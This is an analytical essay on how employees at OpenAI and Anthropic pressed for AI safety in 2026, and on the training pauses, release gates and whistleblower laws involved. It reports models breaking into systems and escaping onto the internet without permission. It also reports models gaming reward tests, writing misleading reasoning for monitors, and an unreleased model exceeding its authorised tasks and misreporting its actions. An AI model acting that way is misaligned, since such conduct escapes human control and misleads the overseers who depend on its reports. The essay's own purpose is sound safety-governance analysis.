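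Mowshowitz agreed with much of this, but thought the word "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures. People who wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown could sign the milder version even if they thought it was too early for one. Szilard had faced the same choice in 1945, when he softened his petition, which gained a few more signatures but weakened its request. The compromise made more sense in 2026 because the July signatories could come back with a stronger request, whereas Szilard had weeks at most. Some signatories spoke more bluntly in September, though the summer's break-ins may have influenced them more than signing had.

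John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. He meant people at each lab would know that people at the others were worried, and would know that the others knew it too. Asch's experiments suggest this could make it easier to object. The statement would have helped less if the senior signatures had led junior staff to think their bosses were already dealing with the problem.

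### What the government did with it

One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as in 2023, but that this one was aimed at a government with little interest in international control. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that public statements from experts make it less risky for politicians to act. Washington's response partly supports both arguments.

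The day after publication, Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, endorsed the statement on 4 August and called for mandatory rules. At the end of September, six technology companies signed a safety pledge at the White House. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) describes the pledge as voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

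The pledge covered safeguards at the companies, but the signatories had asked for government support for an international effort. The dialogue that the United States and China had begun by late September was closer to their request, though nobody has shown that the statement prompted it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "HOAX" after Amodei's September essay. On this evidence, the government heard the signatories' request but did not do what they asked.

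### Brockman's donation and the state bills

Staff at OpenAI had more success over the political donations of the company's president, Brockman. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, writes that the group campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation.

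Some researchers openly criticised the donations. At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as calling it "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the episode using internal Slack messages. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026) attributes his decision to fear of losing talent to Anthropic, which is the kind of leverage one would expect scarce researchers to have.

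The staff probably did stop the second donation, because Brockman's own explanation fits their account, though he could also have meant the distraction of bad press. Either way, Leading the Future had already done much of its work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), it and a rival network had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that on one New York race, where Alex Bores, who had written a state bill to regulate AI, lost in June. Leading the Future still reported $34 million in hand in late October, so losing Brockman's second gift didn't leave it short of money.

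OpenAI also changed its position on state laws. Curi reports that the company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told her they had helped move the company away from resisting such laws. An OpenAI spokesperson said the speed at which its own technology was advancing ultimately drove its positions. Other people close to the companies told Curi that executives were adapting to public anger and wanted to shape rules they now thought inevitable.

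OpenAI did change its position, and staff pressure may have been one of several causes, but most of the evidence that staff caused the change comes from the staff themselves. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. That source had no reason to flatter the researchers, but an outsider may not know how OpenAI makes its decisions.

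### Three dismissals

On 1 October, the day after the news about Brockman, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety and had posted publicly about the dangers of AI. Three weeks earlier, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he could say so.

OpenAI said three researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not said publicly what each person did.

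Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own version of events in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He claims that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. In a statement to Forlini, OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct, without linking it to METR or the break-in. However, The Straits Times reports that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

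Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it, and he says he removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang says OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported herself within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

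We can't tell from this who is right. A company investigating a security failure has good reasons to control information, and it may have privacy reasons for not publishing details about former staff. But Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still working out its rules during the investigation. It would help to see the written rules from that time and to know whether OpenAI punished anyone else who did the same things.

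The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI was justified. Employees who don't know which act led to the dismissals may avoid anything that resembles it, including legitimate work with outside evaluators. The three asked OpenAI to specify how staff may work with outside groups, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to honour Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access. Altman made that promise before the letter, so keeping it wouldn't show that the letter had worked.

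### Calls to stop training

By late November some employees wanted much more than a change in lobbying. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026, *AI employees sound alarm*) that many employees no longer thought the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some believed researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

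The sources were worried because companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat. Models have also begun to show less of their reasoning, and sometimes write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. A researcher told Mills that once models are smarter than people, they will be able to trick them, and many current safety methods will then fail.

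Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies. This would protect the public from misuse, but it wouldn't contain a model that escapes on its own. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security, and OpenAI said it had adopted requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company attributed these steps to staff objections, and Wright notes that both went on training more powerful models. The demand to stop therefore counts as heard but not met. We don't know how many employees share it, because Mills's sources were anonymous. Many of the people who raised such fears in September had used their own names.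 The October dismissals may have made employees afraid to do so, but people discussing secret models have always had reasons to stay anonymous.

### Policy positions and capability work

| Campaign | Effect on policy, contracts or leadership | Effect on capability work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Stopped Google's part and changed its terms for military work until 2025 | None sought |
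| Letter for Altman, 2023 | Stopped the board from removing him | Helped it continue without a break |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Heard | None sought |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Heard | No immediate change sought |
| Brockman's donation, 2026 | Probably stopped the second $25 million | None sought |
| OpenAI and state bills, 2026 | OpenAI changed its position, but the staff's part is unproven | None sought |
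| Calls to stop training, 2026 | No separate effect shown | Heard |

The last column is mostly empty because staff seldom asked their employers to slow capability work. They won when the company could agree to their demands without losing much. Maven was a small contract for Google, and the $25 million was Brockman's own money. A long pause in training would hurt a lab far more, and its managers would expect rivals to use the time to overtake it.

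Staff have also not fully tested their leverage on this question. In 2023 OpenAI's employees threatened to leave if the board refused their demand, but no large group of researchers is known to have threatened to stop work on a model unless it passes a particular safety test. Such a threat would be more believable if researchers at several labs made it together, because managers at each lab would have less reason to fear that a rival would carry on.

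## Have safety rules and reporting channels stopped or delayed a model?

Frontier AI labs already have rules that staff could threaten to enforce, called release gates. A release gate requires a model to pass set safety tests before anyone trains it further, uses it or releases it. A worried researcher can then point to a failed test instead of threatening to leave. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training or releases in 2026, so we can check how much of this was due to their release gates.

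### How a release gate works

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold would make an existing danger significantly worse, so it needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold would create a new kind of danger, so it needs those safeguards even during development.

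A decision goes through five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, so that they can see its full ability.
2. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for deeper tests.
3. If it has, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
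4. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, accepts or rejects the recommendation.
5. A board committee on safety and security oversees the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group therefore can't block a release alone. The board committee is a stronger check, and it became more independent in September 2024, when Sam Altman left and Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter became chair, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that the committee could request delays, but he wouldn't say whether it ever had.

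Earlier safety checks were easy to get around. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

Companies also interpret their own rules. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model at the High threshold for cyberattacks without the safeguards its safety framework required against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that could also act on their own for long periods. The framework mentions such autonomy where it explains the danger but not where it lists the safeguards, so the Midas Project's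 reading is closer to the text, though OpenAI's is possible.

The framework even allows for the race argument. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit publicly that it is doing so, and stay more protective than the rival. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

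### Anthropic drops a promise

In its 2023 scaling policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise in February 2026, which The Next Web called a retreat from a unilateral commitment. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors pressed ahead wouldn't help anyone.

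Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. It also promises to delay development if it has a significant lead over its rivals and the danger is serious. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it lost that lead.

Kaplan has a point, because a pause by one careful company could put a less careful one ahead. But the new promise is weakest in a close race, when companies have the strongest incentive to skimp on safety. A company with a three-week lead would have to wait only three weeks. Anthropic also rewrote its rule as its models approached the point where the rule might constrain them, so outsiders have less reason to rely on the next one.

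### Pauses after the break-ins

After the July break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a safer way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

A second warning came from a test of Astra, a forthcoming OpenAI model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue.

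OpenAI gave more details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI gave safety research priority in the move to the more secure systems. It had also started monitoring far more of its models' activity, and this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

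Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI's Critical threshold partly explains the delay, since the company had committed to it before building the model. But OpenAI had not yet decided what safeguards a Critical model would need, and had to work them out during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, and the company had released the model by 11 September. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set the standard for safeguards first or fitted it to what it could build in time.

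On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed pauses of its own. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that the company had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped running its own. It had also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic had previously argued that it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its guardrails. So its written policy doesn't seem to have triggered these pauses, and the break-ins are the obvious cause.

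Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. The moves began in April, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, so they can't have started as a response to the July break-ins or the staff statement on pacing.

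Some people in the industry credited that statement with the training pauses. Nolan quotes Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who asked whether the pauses were a "success story" for the statement. In its post, OpenAI attributes the pauses to the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results and doesn't mention the statement. The signatures may have made it easier for executives to justify a pause, but there is much better evidence that the break-in and the test results were causes.

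Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that some internet users suspected the pause was marketing, or wondered whether labs would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders would struggle to tell a safety pause from a failed run. But the break-in was real and embarrassing, and OpenAI described the new security work in detail, which counts against these suspicions. Altman said that the pause would affect later releases and that he still expected a new model soon, so the immediate commercial cost was probably small.

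### The model OpenAI shelved

The August measures didn't prevent another escape. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September one of OpenAI's internal models got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, and that the company delayed training its most powerful models. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report in The Verge, says the pause began on 20 September and also covered evaluations and any use of those models with tools.

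OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, who heads OpenAI's safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stays within the tasks people have authorised, and the other tested whether it reports its own actions accurately (Kanchwala 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). A model that does poorly on both is especially worrying because it may do something forbidden and then hide it.

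Test results are the best explanation for this decision, since the person responsible for safety named the tests and said what went wrong. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) says researchers raised concerns during testing, so staff objections probably played a part too. Test results and staff objections are hard to separate because staff design the tests and interpret the results. Required safety tests can help worried researchers by giving them evidence that managers have already agreed to consider.

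Public pressure may also have made OpenAI stricter. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting earlier that month, after resignations and widely read warnings, Altman discussed a joint pause with rival labs. If OpenAI published the scores it required before and after the summer, we could check whether it had raised the pass mark. If the pass mark had stayed the same, the tests alone would explain the decision.

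OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The tests therefore stopped one model, but customers waited only about a month longer than planned for a new one. That may have been enough time to correct the behaviour, in which case the tests worked as intended. Tests of this kind make a company fix a model before selling it, but they don't address whether the company should be building stronger ones.

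In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it, because the same executives could decide differently next time, when a delay might cost them more.

The September escape also shows that a model can do harm while its developers are still training it, so a safety check at release comes too late for some dangers. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company now monitors every internal use that involves tools, having learned that isolated computing environments can't contain highly capable models on their own.

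### Anthropic postpones pretraining

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November until at least January. He said the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.

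The company took three other steps:

- It moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Existing models stayed on sale.
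- It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz describes this as an experiment.

Moving staff off the capability teams may matter more than the six-week delay itself. At full strength, those teams could have used that time to prepare a better training run and made up much of the delay, which will be harder with fewer people.

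Amodei called six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of that lead. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of progress at that rate equals about twelve weeks at the previous year's. But Anthropic wouldn't lose all of that progress during a delay, because it can keep improving the models it already has.

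The 14-day wait is a small restriction now, but it would become a larger one if AI development kept accelerating. If Anthropic trained such a model every ten weeks, the wait would keep the newest one out of capability research 20% of the time. If it trained one every four weeks, that share would rise to half. Researchers could still use the previous model while they waited, so the wait would slow the use of AI to build better AI but not stop it.

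Anthropic's reasons for doing this are less clear than OpenAI's reasons for shelving its model. Axios reported employees' doubts about unreleased models on 24 November, six days before the essay. The article can't have caused the pretraining delay, because an Anthropic spokesperson mentioned the delay in it, but the internal objections behind the article might have. Amodei had also been calling for a slower pace since September, and the company would have looked inconsistent if it had continued exactly as before.

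Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have reacted badly. Other news could explain the rise, but it is some evidence against the idea that a listed company can't afford to wait. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances outsiders couldn't see have at times forced its decisions.

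The essay also answers part of Jackson's complaint. Amodei proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a power to block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities. He wants states to remain free to go further, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points but thinks Anthropic's own safety standards are "woefully inadequate". Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human ability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

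### What caused each delay?

The American government had already shown that it could order labs to hold back models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar abilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and offer the model in restricted tiers.

| Delay in 2026 | How long it lasted | What continued | Best-supported cause |
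| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 taken offline, from June | Several weeks | Training | Government order |
| Full release of GPT-5.6 | Unclear | Restricted access | Government pressure |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller runs and safety work | Break-in and test results |
| Anthropic's riskier training, summer | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Other training | Break-ins |
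| OpenAI's strongest models, September | Unclear | Work on other models | Another escape |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released, successor in November | Development of later models | Test results |
| Anthropic's pretraining, November | At least six weeks | Existing models and alignment research | Unclear |

OpenAI hasn't said in its posts who ordered its pauses, though under its framework the decision belongs to Altman or someone he appoints. For Anthropic we have only Amodei's account. Minutes of the executives' meetings on these decisions would show whether staff objections decided any of them. On the public evidence, tests or break-ins explain each delay in the table better than staff objections do, although employees ran the tests and investigated the break-ins.

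### From "Right to Warn" to company policies

Gates deal with models, and an employee may be worried about something no test covers. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them stayed anonymous. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop punishing critics through their shares
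- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks in public after other channels have failed.

They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the dangers they feared were not yet regulated.

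The companies met some of these requests. OpenAI had already begun releasing former staff from promises not to criticise it, and in October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic's scaling policy of the same month let staff report violations anonymously and included a promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep people from raising safety concerns. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. No frontier lab is known to have accepted the fourth request. That is understandable, because a company can't easily let each employee decide when to publish its secrets, but it leaves employees with no approved way to go public if the board hears their concerns and does nothing.

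Under its framework, OpenAI also lets employees ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. The summary can give an employee who is uneasy about a release specific grounds to challenge it. For example, if she learns that the group advised against the release, she can ask why it went ahead.

Few people are publicly known to have used these channels. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote in a memo to board members that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says the company told him the memo was a major reason, while OpenAI denies that it fired him for raising concerns. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged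 staff from contacting regulators. Neither case is known to have delayed a model. Successful reports may be missing from the public record, because a company that quietly fixes a problem has no reason to announce who found it.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most relevant American law. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. This makes release gates more useful to objectors, because an employee whose company skips a test may now have a legal violation to report. But a company can change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so an employee can't use the law to hold Anthropic to the promise it dropped in February.

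The law also forbids retaliation against certain employees who report a violation or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model escaped its developer's control. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

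The law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so someone who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did, might not qualify. It covers reports to managers, the state's attorney general and federal authorities, but not posts on social media. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports received, which should be the first official data on how much people use the law.

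The European Union's existing whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. People who go public generally have legal protection only if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. A researcher in San Francisco could use it, but might find it hard to enforce European rights against an American employer.

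The United States had no equivalent federal law at the end of 2025. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act that May with support from both parties, but it was still in committee seven months later. The bill would protect people who report legal violations, security weaknesses or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, and would stop employers from making staff sign those rights away.

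These laws are all designed for someone who knows of a violation or a particular danger. Coxon knew of neither. He objected to private companies racing to build superintelligence at all, which is legal. A researcher who shares his view could try arguing that the whole project is a substantial danger, but she would probably struggle to show that the danger was specific enough. Her legal position would be much stronger if she reported that her company had hidden a failed test.

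### Evaluators inside the labs

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff the employee-like access Amodei had promised. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

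Outside evaluators can check claims that the public otherwise has to take on trust. METR reached its estimate of Anthropic's speed by reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. Evaluators with similar access could find out whether Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capability research, or whether a training pause covered the work a company said it covered. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad-hoc decisions to slow down. Evaluators can help verify the pacing, but making it predictable requires rules that a company can't drop when they become burdensome.

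External evaluators also give worried employees someone to talk to outside the chain of command. An employee's confidentiality agreement may prevent her from publishing a test result, but an evaluator who already has access can look at it with her and judge whether it matters. This works only if she knows what she is allowed to say. After Korbak's disputed claim that OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, some staff will probably avoid the evaluators until companies put clear rules in writing.

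Embedded evaluators have no power to stop a model and depend on the company for access. Amodei wants the law to require their presence, which would at least prevent a company from removing them after an unwelcome report.
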